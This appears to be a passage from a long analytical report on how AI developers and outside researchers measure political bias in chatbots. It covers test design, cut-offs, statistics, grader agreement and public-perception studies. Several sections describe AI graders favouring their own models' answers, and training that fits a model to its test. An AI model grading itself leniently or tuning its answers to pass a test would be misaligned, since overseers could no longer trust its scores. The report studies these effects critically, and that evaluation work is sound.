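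Even a precise estimate of β would not show the cause. A model trained to meet its developer's sincere view of fairness should do better on that developer's test, even if the developer did not design the test to favor it. Researchers could learn more by running every developer's questions, along with new ones from outsiders, on every model with the same settings. Graders should not know which model wrote an answer or who wrote the question.

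If a rerun of the developer's test gave a score below the published one, the likely causes would be a different set-up or selective publication. If the rerun matched but the model did worse on new questions using the same definition of bias, the likely cause would be training towards the test. If the model did worse only under other definitions of bias, the disagreement would be about what counts as fair.

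Researchers would also need to record the exact version of each model and who funded every outside test, including rival developers and political donors. To measure selective publication directly, they would need the unpublished runs, which only the developers can supply. For the rest of the work, they could start with Anthropic's prompts but would also need the questions that OpenAI and Meta have not published.

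## Which design choices can move a political bias score?

Two honest testers can give the same model quite different political bias scores. Each has to define bias, choose topics, word the prompts, set up the model, choose a grader and combine thousands of grades into one number. Most of the options are defensible, and any of these choices can move the score by as much as the one to three points that separated the top four models in Anthropic's test.

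### Equal help and open questions

Anthropic concedes that other measures of political bias "might show quite different results" from its own. Results could differ, for example, for a model that helps both sides equally on request but leans one way when a user asks an open question.

Suppose a model writes equally good speeches for and against a higher minimum wage, but when a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise, it gives four sentences on better pay and one on lost jobs. The speeches would pass a paired comparison, which doesn't include the answer to the open question. A user who asks for a speech chooses the side, and the model only has to argue it well. With an open question, the model also decides which considerations come first and how much space each gets. Training can make the speeches equally good without changing how the model makes those decisions.

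One of the character traits Anthropic has trained into Claude is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The paired test doesn't measure this, and even its opinion prompts ("would you support…") could miss a lean. For example, a model might support raising the minimum wage and oppose freezing it, and argue both positions equally well. A grader who compares only evidence and persuasiveness could rate the two answers as similarly helpful, though both favour the increase.

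OpenAI's method has the opposite weakness. It can detect the lopsided answer to the open question, but it scores each answer separately, so it could miss a model that writes a strong speech for one side and an adequate one for the other.

*Clash of Languages* measures both kinds of behaviour. On each topic, a model writes some passages arguing for a position, some arguing against it, and some answering a neutral request. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier is trained to separate the "for" passages from the "against" ones. The researchers then check which group the neutral passages resemble more. This avoids imposing an outsider's idea of the centre, but it can't show whether the model argued both sides equally well, so the researchers also graded pairs of opposing passages with Anthropic's rubric.

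### Which topics count

In those graded pairs, the 11 models were even-handed 85.5% of the time overall, but only 60% to 75% of the time on gender, immigration and climate change, and more than 82% of the time on each of the other 11 topics. If the three difficult topics averaged 68%, the others must have averaged about 90%. A test that left out the difficult topics would give the same models a score of about 90%, while a test that drew half its pairs from them would give about 79%.

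Anthropic says an ideal test might give more weight to topics that matter more to the public. That could lower scores if models handle the topics people argue about most worse than others. OpenAI took many of its topics from party platforms, which cover what the parties choose to fight about and may leave out issues that neither party emphasises.

AI developers have a stake in AI regulation and copyright, but neither is among the example topics that Anthropic and OpenAI give. Critics can check Anthropic's full list for both because it is public, but OpenAI has published only examples.

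Including AI regulation as a topic would barely affect the overall score. One topic accounts for nine of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, so a model that failed every pair on AI regulation would lose only two-thirds of a percentage point. In OpenAI's test, one topic accounts for five of about 500 questions. A developer could therefore publish an excellent average for a model with a severe slant on the rules for the developer's own industry, and readers would need a separate score for that topic to see the slant.

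*Clash of Languages* does include AI regulation, and it is one of the topics on which the models were even-handed more than 82% of the time, which is mildly reassuring. But the prompts asked models to support or oppose "algorithmic governance", which could mean either governing algorithms or governing by algorithm. The figure also combines models from nine developers, so it can't show whether any one model favours its developer.

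### Wording, tasks and language

Anthropic's prompts use calm phrases such as "argue that" and "what research backs up". OpenAI's set includes angry prompts, which drew the most biased answers. Both approaches make sense, since OpenAI reports that the milder questions resemble typical ChatGPT use, while the charged ones show how a model behaves under pressure.

The mix determines the average. Suppose a model scores 0.25 for bias on charged questions and 0.03 on all others. OpenAI's mix has two charged questions out of five, which gives

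(2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.03) / 5 ≈ 0.12.

With one charged question in five, the score would fall 37%, to about 0.07. That drop is larger than the 30% improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5. OpenAI used the same questions for all its models, so a different mix of questions can't explain that improvement, but it would affect comparisons between scores from different versions of the test.

The weight given to each type of task can also affect the score. Anthropic's test counts a funny story as much as an evaluation of the evidence, because each topic appears once in each of the nine task types. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's usage data by the newsletter Free Systems, found that nearly half of US political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, and 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. Weighting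 the tasks by use would raise the score of a model that explains evenly but jokes unevenly, and lower the score of a model that does the reverse.

Small differences in wording also affect the score. In *Clash of Languages*, 88% of the variation in where neutral passages fell was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. The ten prompts for each such combination differed only in genre, in the aspect of the topic and in a phrase such as "about" or "regarding". The paper attributes this variation to wording because it remained when the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' output. But the paper also estimates that the choice of prompt could account for at most 45% of this variation, so some of the rest may be measurement noise. In either case, testing a model with one prompt per topic gives little information about it.

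Prompt language accounted for 62% of the remaining, more systematic variation, and the choice of model for 12%. The same models can therefore score differently in Spanish or Hindi, which OpenAI's US English scores don't cover.

### Who gets a system prompt

When Anthropic compared six models in November 2025, it did not run them all the same way. In the table, "thinking" means that a model writes out reasoning before it answers.

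| Model | Thinking | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Off | Yes, from Claude.ai |
| GPT-5 | Low | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lowest setting | No |
| Grok 4 | On | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not stated | Yes |

Claude's system prompt includes instructions to make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, use neutral terms and avoid unsolicited opinions, which are behaviours the test measures. GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions.

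Anthropic says it included publicly available system prompts to make the set-ups as comparable as possible. It warns that it could not keep every factor constant and that differences in configuration might affect the results. It also says that system prompts can "appreciably influence" even-handedness, and invites others to rerun the test with different settings.

The rule is reasonable, since a tester can't use a prompt that a rival keeps secret. But it gave an advantage to developers that publish their prompts, including Anthropic. Gemini came first without a prompt, so a model can score well without one. GPT-5 finished five points behind Sonnet 4.5, but it is impossible to tell from the published figures how much of that gap would remain if both models had the same instructions.

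Running each model with and without a system prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. The results with the prompt would be useful to people who use Claude.ai, and those without it to businesses that use the API.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports many safety results both with and without the system prompt, but it gives the political results only with the prompt. The prompt made a large difference to some of the other results. For example, Sonnet 5 handled 63% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately without it and 90% with it. The prompt may affect political answers much less, but Anthropic evidently expects some effect, because it encourages API customers to use its even-handedness wording or something similar.

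The thinking setting can also affect the score. In November 2025, Anthropic found that switching it on did not significantly improve Claude's results. According to the June card, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all gave more even-handed answers with thinking on. A tester who left thinking off because of the earlier result would have put the later models at a disadvantage.

### Cut-offs and averages

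Anthropic's cut-off of 0.5 for an even-handed pair also affects the score. Suppose the grader gives five pairs probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. Four of them pass, so the score is 80%. It would also be fair to use a cut-off of 0.8, which only two pairs would pass, for a score of 40%, or to average the probabilities, which gives 68%.

When Anthropic checked Claude's grades against GPT-5's, it lowered the threshold for "opposing perspectives" from 0.5 to 0.1 because that matched GPT-5's judgements best. At 0.5, Claude must have marked fewer answers as hedged than GPT-5 did. The published percentages on this measure, such as 46% for Opus 4.1, use 0.5 and would probably be higher at 0.1. Anthropic did not change the even-handedness threshold because the two graders already agreed well enough.

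Averages can also hide the direction of a bias. A model that refuses 5% of requests from each side has the same average refusal rate as one that refuses 10% from conservatives and none from liberals. In *Clash of Languages*, the failed pairs favoured the "pro" side 11.5 times as often as the "con" side. "Pro" does not always mean left, since it includes support for national identity and defence operations. Still, a model whose failures nearly all favour one side has a different problem from one whose failures are evenly split, and both could score 85%.

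OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show whether bias leans left or right either. Readers know that charged liberal questions affected ChatGPT most only because OpenAI also reported results by the slant of the question.

Even routine software changes can move a score. For the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic changed how its system handles answers that appear partly in a separate document instead of in the chat, and the scores of older models shifted slightly. Anthropic disclosed the change and left Claude Fable 5 out of the chart because it had not rerun that model. Both were good practice, but readers still can't safely compare scores from different system cards, because the software may have changed between them.

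### A small share of what?

OpenAI's estimate of less than 0.01% covers all ChatGPT responses. The rate among political ones depends on how many responses count as political. If all the biased responses come from political conversations, then

rate among political responses = rate among all responses / political share of use.

OpenAI doesn't publish the political share, so most of the table's figures come from Claude. The table uses 0.01% as the actual rate, although OpenAI gives it as an upper limit.

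| What counts as political | Share of use | Rate of bias among political responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai in the US on election day 2026, broad definition | 10% | 0.10% |
| Claude.ai in the US, one week before the midterms, broad definition | 5.75% | 0.17% |
| Round figure for illustration | 1% | 1% |
| Same week, only elections and voting | 0.51% | 2% |
| Claude in the US, April and May 2026, politics as the main topic | 0.5% | 2% |

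The measured share of conversations that are political varies twentyfold, mostly because definitions of "political" differ. Anthropic's broad definition includes academic research on public policy and help with government services. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* put the share at about half a percent, using a category called "politics and public record", which ranked 66th of 189 topics. Timing explains little of the difference, since the same analysis found that a state primary raised the political share in that state by only about a fifth.

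The broad 5.75% is the better rough guide, because the narrow definitions probably make the rate look too high. A biased answer about parenting or gender roles would count in OpenAI's estimate but might not count as a conversation about politics. The guide is still rough because ChatGPT's users may differ from Claude's, and a share of conversations is not quite the same as a share of responses.

Even then, the rate would be higher on charged questions. If a tenth of political questions were charged and all the biased answers came from those questions, 1.7% of the answers to them would be biased.

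### How precise is 94%?

If the 1,350 pairs were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 94% would have a standard error of

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1,350) ≈ 0.0065,

or 0.65 percentage points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, and doubling it gives roughly the 95% margin of error.

The pairs are not independent, because nine of them share each topic. A model that gives weaker help to one side of the abortion debate will probably do so in the essay, the story and the joke. The second failure on a topic then tells a tester less than the first. Statisticians allow for this with a "design effect", which for groups of nine is

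1 + (9 − 1) × ρ,

where ρ measures how alike the results within a topic are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). Dividing 1,350 by the design effect gives the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,350 | 0.65 points |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 519 | 1.04 points |
| 0.5 | 5 | 270 | 1.45 points |
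| 1 | 9 | 150 | 1.94 points |

Anthropic has not published ρ, but anyone who reruns the test can calculate it. Gemini's three-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 has a margin of error of about 1.6 points if ρ is 0, 2.5 points if it is 0.2, and 3.5 points if it is 0.5, in which case the lead could be due to chance. These margins may be somewhat too wide, because both models faced the same prompts and a difficult topic would lower both scores. The one-point difference that Anthropic reported in April 2026 between Opus 4.7 (95%) and Sonnet 4.6 (96%) is too small to interpret even if ρ is 0.

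The larger errors are for readers who want to know about US politics in general, of which the 150 topics are only a sample. Readers who care only about those 150 topics can use smaller ones. Neither set of errors accounts for mistakes in the design, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not correct those mistakes.

### The best of ten runs

Publishing the best of several runs inflates a bias score, just as it inflates a leaderboard score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten equally good runs is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value.

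Rerunning the same prompts doesn't change the topics, so the simple standard error of 0.65 points is the better guide here. A model with a true score of 94% would then get an average best score of

94 + 1.54 × 0.65 ≈ 95%.

That one-point gain comes from luck alone and is enough to match Opus 4.1. Further runs add little, since the best of 100 would be only about 1.6 points too high. The gain would be larger if runs vary more than this, as Anthropic warns they may.

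Small design choices can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a tester makes six decisions, such as which topics to include and where to put the cut-off, and each moves the score by one point. The model would then score six points higher on the most flattering version of the test than on the least flattering. A tester can end up with a flattering version without planning to, because someone who sees a disappointing score may look harder for flaws in the design than someone who sees a good one, and will often find a real flaw to correct.

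Neither company says in its announcement how many full runs it did to get the published scores. Anthropic does disclose that it also tried Claude with thinking switched on. The companies could remove the problem by publishing every complete run, as critics of private testing on Chatbot Arena have proposed for that site.

### Training towards the test

A developer can also move the score by changing the model instead of the test. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models, and Anthropic says it both trains and evaluates Claude for even-handedness. It is sensible to use a test to find weaknesses and then fix them. Neither company says it trained a model on the test questions.

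Training can still fit a model too closely to one kind of question. In a common method, the model answers practice prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training reinforces whatever scored well. If the practice prompts and rubric resemble the test, the model may learn habits that score well, such as giving both essays the same number of headings and statistics. These habits would do little for a user who asks an angry question or raises the subject late in a long conversation.

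*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* shows how far training on similar prompts can move Anthropic's even-handedness score, in this case downward. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on answers they had deliberately slanted to the left or right, and its score fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. When they labeled each training prompt with the slant of its answer and then asked the trained model for unbiased answers, it scored 64.8%. The experiment by Phan and colleagues on another small model suggests that training can raise scores just as strongly.

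The 1,350 test pairs in the slanting experiment were new to the model, but they covered the same categories and types of task as the practice prompts. New questions can therefore be more or less similar to the practice prompts, and what the results show depends on how similar they are.

| New questions | A drop in the score suggests |
|---|---|
| Same topics and tasks, new wording | The model memorised the published prompts |
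| New topics and tasks, same calm style | It learned to be fair only on familiar subjects and tasks |
| Angry, open or multi-turn questions | It learned to be fair only on this style of request |

A drop could also mean that the new questions are harder. To check, a tester can give the new questions to models that the developer trained before the test existed. Suppose a new model falls from 99% on the published pairs to 93% on the new ones, while an older model falls from 95% to 93%. The older model's result suggests that the new questions are two points harder, which leaves four points that training towards the test could explain. With 1,350 new pairs, the margin of error on those four points would be about 2.3 points if the pairs were independent, or 3.7 if ρ were 0.2, so a few dozen pairs would be far too few.

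Anthropic's prompts have been online since November 2025, so later models from any developer may have been unintentionally trained on them. OpenAI's unpublished questions are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't rerun them. A tester could publish most of the questions and keep some secret, but the secret ones would need regular replacement because sending them to a model through the developer's API also sends them to the developer.

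## Does a model favour itself when it acts as the grader?

Some AI models favour their own answers when they act as graders, though by less than early studies suggested. Once researchers control for answer quality, the effect is usually a few percentage points, and some graders show none. Anthropic checked its results with another company's model, but the check was too small to rule out an effect of that size. OpenAI reported no such check. Graders from different companies can also agree because they apply the same slanted standard of neutrality.

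### From a rubric to a score

A grader reads one prompt that contains the rubric, the user's request and the answer, or two answers if the test compares them. The rubric ends with a list of options, such as the letters A, B and C. The tester can have the grader write a letter or look at the probability it assigns to each one.

These two methods can produce different verdicts. Suppose a grader gives A (the first answer is better) a probability of 0.35, B (the second is better) 0.20, and C (similarly helpful) 0.45. The pair fails under Anthropic's rule because C is below 0.5. If the grader instead writes its most probable letter, it writes C and the pair passes.

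Anthropic used probabilities for Claude but written verdicts for GPT-5, because GPT-5's probabilities were not available. Anthropic acknowledges that this prevented it from calibrating the two graders perfectly. Some of the disagreement between them may come from this difference in method.

Probabilities also show weak preferences. If a grader assigns a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 4 and 0.4 to a rating of 5, its average rating is 4.4, but its written verdict would be 4.

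### The first experiments

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to summarise news articles. Each model then chose between two unlabelled summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. All three tended to prefer their own. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders, because swapping the two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

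GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training models to recognise their own writing better increased their preference for it in proportion. When the researchers attached false author labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name on one of the two sets of articles. Bowman worked at both Anthropic and New York University, so at least one person at the company knew of the problem well before it used Claude to grade Claude.

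News summaries have no answer key, though, and a model that prefers its own summary may simply have written the better one.

### Favouritism or good judgement?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual and coding questions whose answers a computer can check. They found that strong models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When exactly one of two mathematics solutions was correct, two of the largest models were right more than 95% of the time that they chose their own over a rival's. But one of these models, Qwen2.5-72B, still chose its own solution 86% of the time when that solution was wrong and the rival's was right.

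Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that this need not be favouritism either. A model that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the grader's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and measured

self-preference = P(grader picks its own worse answer) − P(grader picks another model's worse answer).

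On reading comprehension questions, for example, Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time and other models' wrong answers 28.8% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves a self-preference of 6.5 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries, none remained.

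More of the self-preference remained on some tasks without an answer key, about a fifth for following general instructions and a third for truthfulness. Political answers are more like these tasks than like mathematics. These figures are less certain, because other AI models had to decide which answer was worse.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the answers fixed and changed the grader. It used four families of open models, each a set of related models from one developer. Answers by Qwen models received 62% support from a Qwen grader and 54% from the other families' graders. On average across the four families, graders gave answers from their own family 6.7 points more support, with a range from 3.4 to 8.4.

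A simpler method, comparing how much a grader supports its own family with how much it supports others, gave misleading results. It made Qwen look very biased and another family, Yi, look unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. Human ratings of quality did not explain the remaining effect, though the two raters agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

Self-preference also varies a lot between models, so a result for one grader is a poor guide to another. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but almost none in weaker Claude models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own output down.

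### The graders that OpenAI and Anthropic used

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main graders in the two developers' tests. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, they compared each grader's scores with the majority vote of five models and subtracted the grader's general leniency. After this adjustment, GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4.6 points out of 100. Claude overscored itself by 1.5 points and GPT-5 by 1.9, so it didn't appear to favour itself. But Claude was one of the five voting models, so the method probably understates its self-preference.

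The difference was larger on coding tasks. Among answers that had failed a check, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Claude's ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 made few grading errors overall, and the mistakes in its own answers may be harder to spot. But when the researchers sorted the answers into four groups by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of them.

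None of these tasks is political. Unusually, the same model writes both answers in each pair in Anthropic's test, so the grader never chooses between its own answer and another model's. A grader that favoured itself would instead rate its own two answers as equally good too often.

*Clash of Languages*, which used Anthropic's rubric, measured whether models favour themselves as graders. Three of the models it tested also served as graders, and the paper compared each one's verdicts on its own answers with the other two graders' verdicts on the same answers.

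| Grader | Extra even-handedness it gave itself | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Command A | 12.9 points | 9.9 to 16.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini | 0.2 points | −2.0 to 2.7 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Flash | −0.5 points | −1.4 to 0.0 |

One of the paper's authors works at Cohere, whose model did worst, so the result is against that author's interest. The comparison does not correct for each grader's general leniency, so some of the 12.9 points may come from Command A grading every model leniently. The results for the other two models are reassuring about self-preference, but neither model is the grader that OpenAI or Anthropic used.

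### What OpenAI checked

OpenAI's grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the four models under test. OpenAI reports validating the grader only against its own reference answers. That comparison can show that the grader applies OpenAI's standard, but not that people outside the company would give similar scores. OpenAI also used the reference answers to improve the grader, so they are not a fresh test of it. The announcement mentions no human raters and no grader from another company.

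Self-preference could matter for OpenAI's main result. The 30% improvement in GPT-5 is only 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bonus that GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench would be 0.046 on such a scale, enough to produce the whole improvement. This comparison is only of size, and GPT-5 may not give itself the same bonus for political answers. A general preference for OpenAI's models would also have helped the two older ones, but Pombal and colleagues found no such preference. GPT-5 graded the OpenAI model gpt-oss-120B slightly harshly.

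OpenAI could settle the matter cheaply by having Claude or Gemini grade the full set of answers, which outsiders don't have.

### What Anthropic checked

To compare graders, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 grade each tested model's answers to 250 pairs of prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and with GPT-5 92% of the time. Anthropic's human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time, and it concludes that the models were "substantially more consistent".

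These percentages look better than they are, because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. With 92% observed agreement and 82% expected by chance, kappa is about 0.55, the figure Anthropic reports for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic reports 0.76 for the two Claude models and calls both figures moderate.

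To see what 0.55 means, suppose each grader marks 100 of 1,000 pairs as uneven. Agreement of 92% leaves 80 disagreements, so both graders would mark the same 60 pairs as uneven, and each would mark 40 that the other passed. When one grader marked a pair as uneven, the other would agree only 60% of the time.

Anthropic notes the problem of unbalanced classes and suggests agreement between human raters as a better benchmark. This comparison works only if the human raters saw a similar mix of pairs. If half of their pairs had been even-handed, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, and the humans would have been more consistent than Claude and GPT-5.

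The check was also small. With 8% disagreement on 250 pairs, the difference between two graders' scores for one model has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.08 / 250) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. A sample of this size would reveal a bonus of 13 points, but it could easily miss one of two or three, which is as large as the gaps among the top four models.

### A correlation that can rest on one model

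Anthropic also compared the overall scores the graders gave each model. The correlation for even-handedness was above 0.99 between the two Claude graders and 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, so 0.86 seems to support the ranking strongly.

But with only six models, one unusual model can produce most of the correlation. Llama 4, which scored far below the rest, accounts for 79% of the variation in Anthropic's main results, measured by squared distance from the average. The table compares the published scores with those of an invented grader that also puts Llama 4 last but reverses the order of the other five.

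| Model | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from the invented grader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 89 |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 89 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 66 |

The correlation between these columns is 0.90, higher than the real figure of 0.86. Without Llama 4, it falls to −0.75. The real GPT-5 scores may be very different, but a high correlation alone can't show that the two graders agreed about Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5. Anthropic could show whether they did by reporting the correlation without Llama 4, or the difference between the graders' scores for each model.

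The two graders' scores also differed most on Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed evasive or lopsided pairs that Claude failed. Llama 4 would probably have scored higher with GPT-5 as the main grader, so Anthropic's choice of grader may have hurt a competitor even if Claude did not favour itself.

*Clash of Languages* found a similar leniency in another OpenAI model. GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% of pairs as even-handed, while Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the same pairs that way. The researchers checked 12 of the 258 main disagreements between the two graders by hand and sided with Gemini in 11. They judged that the OpenAI model gave credit for producing text even when the text did not do what the user had asked. This supports Claude's stricter reading of the rubric. It also shows that changing the grader can move a score by 11 points without any self-preference.

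### Why agreement is not enough

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, objected to Anthropic's test because a model was grading itself. Anthropic had already written in its original announcement that the results were "not strongly dependent on which model was used as the grader". That is a fair reply to the charge that Claude simply gave itself high marks, though the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

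A broader concern is that all the graders may share the same bias. Suppose every grader regards "undocumented immigrant" as neutral and "illegal alien" as loaded. An answer that uses the first term will pass with all of them, though many conservatives will consider it slanted. According to Harrison, Hall favours measuring how users perceive a model's answers, which avoids relying on an AI model's idea of neutrality.

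*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) provides some evidence that graders share a slant. It used three graders from different companies: Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their scores agreed closely, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.91. The graders also scored three control answers on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The average scores were 50 for the left-leaning answer, −62 for the right-leaning one, and 15.5 for the balanced one, on which the graders differed very little.

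Either all three graders rate centrist answers as slightly left-wing, or the researchers' balanced answer really did lean left. One control answer isn't enough to show which, and adding a fourth AI grader probably wouldn't help. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test by a company that makes AI testing software, found that GPT-4.1 was the most left-leaning model both in its own answers and in its judgements of others. A grader may therefore share the slant it is supposed to detect.

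Low agreement among people can also be informative. If liberals and conservatives disagree about which answers are equally helpful, that reflects a real difference in what they consider fair. AI graders could be more consistent than people because they all favour the same side.

### Using graders from several companies

The easiest remedy for self-preference is to choose a grader from a model family that is not under test. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude as its main grader and tested no Anthropic models. When a test covers every major developer, no such grader is left, but the tester can still ignore each grader's verdicts on its own family. The tester then has to correct for differences in leniency between the graders, because otherwise a model would gain or lose several points depending on which graders remained.

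A panel that votes is another option. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Voting does less about errors that the graders share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the answer key. Kohli estimated how many independent graders the panel was worth with the formula

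n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2. If the correlation stayed the same, three graders would be worth 1.7, and no panel of any size would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main set of questions, and its best member 71.8%.

The correlation may be higher or lower for political judgements than for these logic questions. Testers can't calculate it without an answer key, so they can't tell how much to trust a panel's agreement.

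### Hiding who wrote the answer

Testers should remove model names from answers, since Panickssery and colleagues found that false labels could reverse a grader's choice. Hiding the names is not enough, because most of the self-preference in these studies appeared when graders saw no names. *UDA* (2025) cites earlier work in which large models favoured themselves less when they saw the real names.

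A grader may favour its own answers because it recognises their style, or just because their text is predictable to it. Awuni and colleagues found that each word or piece of a word was about twice as predictable to graders in their own family's answers as in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability and a clearer one with self-recognition and length, so the cause is uncertain.

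Rewriting every answer in a standard style would hide more of the clues to which model wrote it. But tone and emphasis are part of what a political bias test measures, so rewriting could also remove the slant the test is meant to detect.

### Human raters from both parties

Of these remedies, only human raters can reveal a slant shared by all the AI graders. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could grade a random sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The tester should report each party's scores separately. If Democrats passed 95% of a model's pairs and Republicans passed 75%, an average of 85% would hide the 20-point gap between them.

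The main drawback is the amount of human grading required. Suppose the human verdict differs from the AI grader's on 15% of pairs, the rate at which Anthropic's human raters disagreed with each other. A sample of 300 pairs would then be enough to estimate the AI grader's average error for one model to within about 4 points. Narrowing that to 2 points would take roughly the full set of 1,350. *Poli-Bias* had two people grade 50 pairs, which is enough to detect a grader that badly misapplies the rubric but not one that slightly favours its own model family.

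Human raters are also biased and may reward the longer essay or the one they agree with. Balancing the panel by party offsets partisan preferences, but not a preference for longer essays that raters from both parties share. When the differences between models are small, a tester would do best to have several companies' models grade every pair and use the human sample to measure how far off those graders are.

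## Do outside tests agree with the developers' own results?

Outside tests support only some of the developers' results. Like the developers, outsiders find that models rarely refuse political requests and do worse on angry questions. A Washington Post test also ranked four companies' models in nearly the same order as Anthropic's test did. But most US studies find that chatbots lean left when asked open political questions. Anthropic's even-handedness score doesn't measure this, and OpenAI reports little or no bias on such questions unless they are emotionally charged. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests asked the models to do.

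### How Americans judge the answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford let the public decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed 10,007 Americans the answers side by side without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the participants made 180,126 evaluations.

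According to Harrison, respondents saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. In one answer that people rated as left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because execution allows no second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

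When the researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance, respondents found the answers less biased and better. In the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later run that covered major models released by late summer 2025. Gemini was the only one without a noticeable left slant, and Grok's was the largest. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

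Democrats saw the slant too, so Republican distrust of technology companies can't explain the result. But the study measures perceptions, and Hall concedes that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong.

A second large study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), measures whether people on each side approve of an answer. Its 7,434 participants made 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 answers to prompts from Reddit users. On average, liberals approved of answers from every model except Grok more than conservatives did, though the lean varied by issue. Approval was lower when the prompt was emotionally charged, which matches what OpenAI found with its own questions. Grok had earlier ranked as the most left-leaning model, and its different result here could reflect changes to Grok or the difference in method.

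### The Washington Post's 30 questions

In June 2026, The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, put the Stanford and Dartmouth questions to six models through their APIs, limiting each answer to 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

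The table uses the percentages in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The article gives the number of questions only as "more than two dozen", but its percentages fit 30 exactly. GPT-5.5's, for example, correspond to 24 answers with only left-leaning arguments, one with only right-leaning arguments and five with both. The table also adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

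| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Out of 30 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 | 52% to 83% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 15 | 33% to 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 13 | 27% to 61% |
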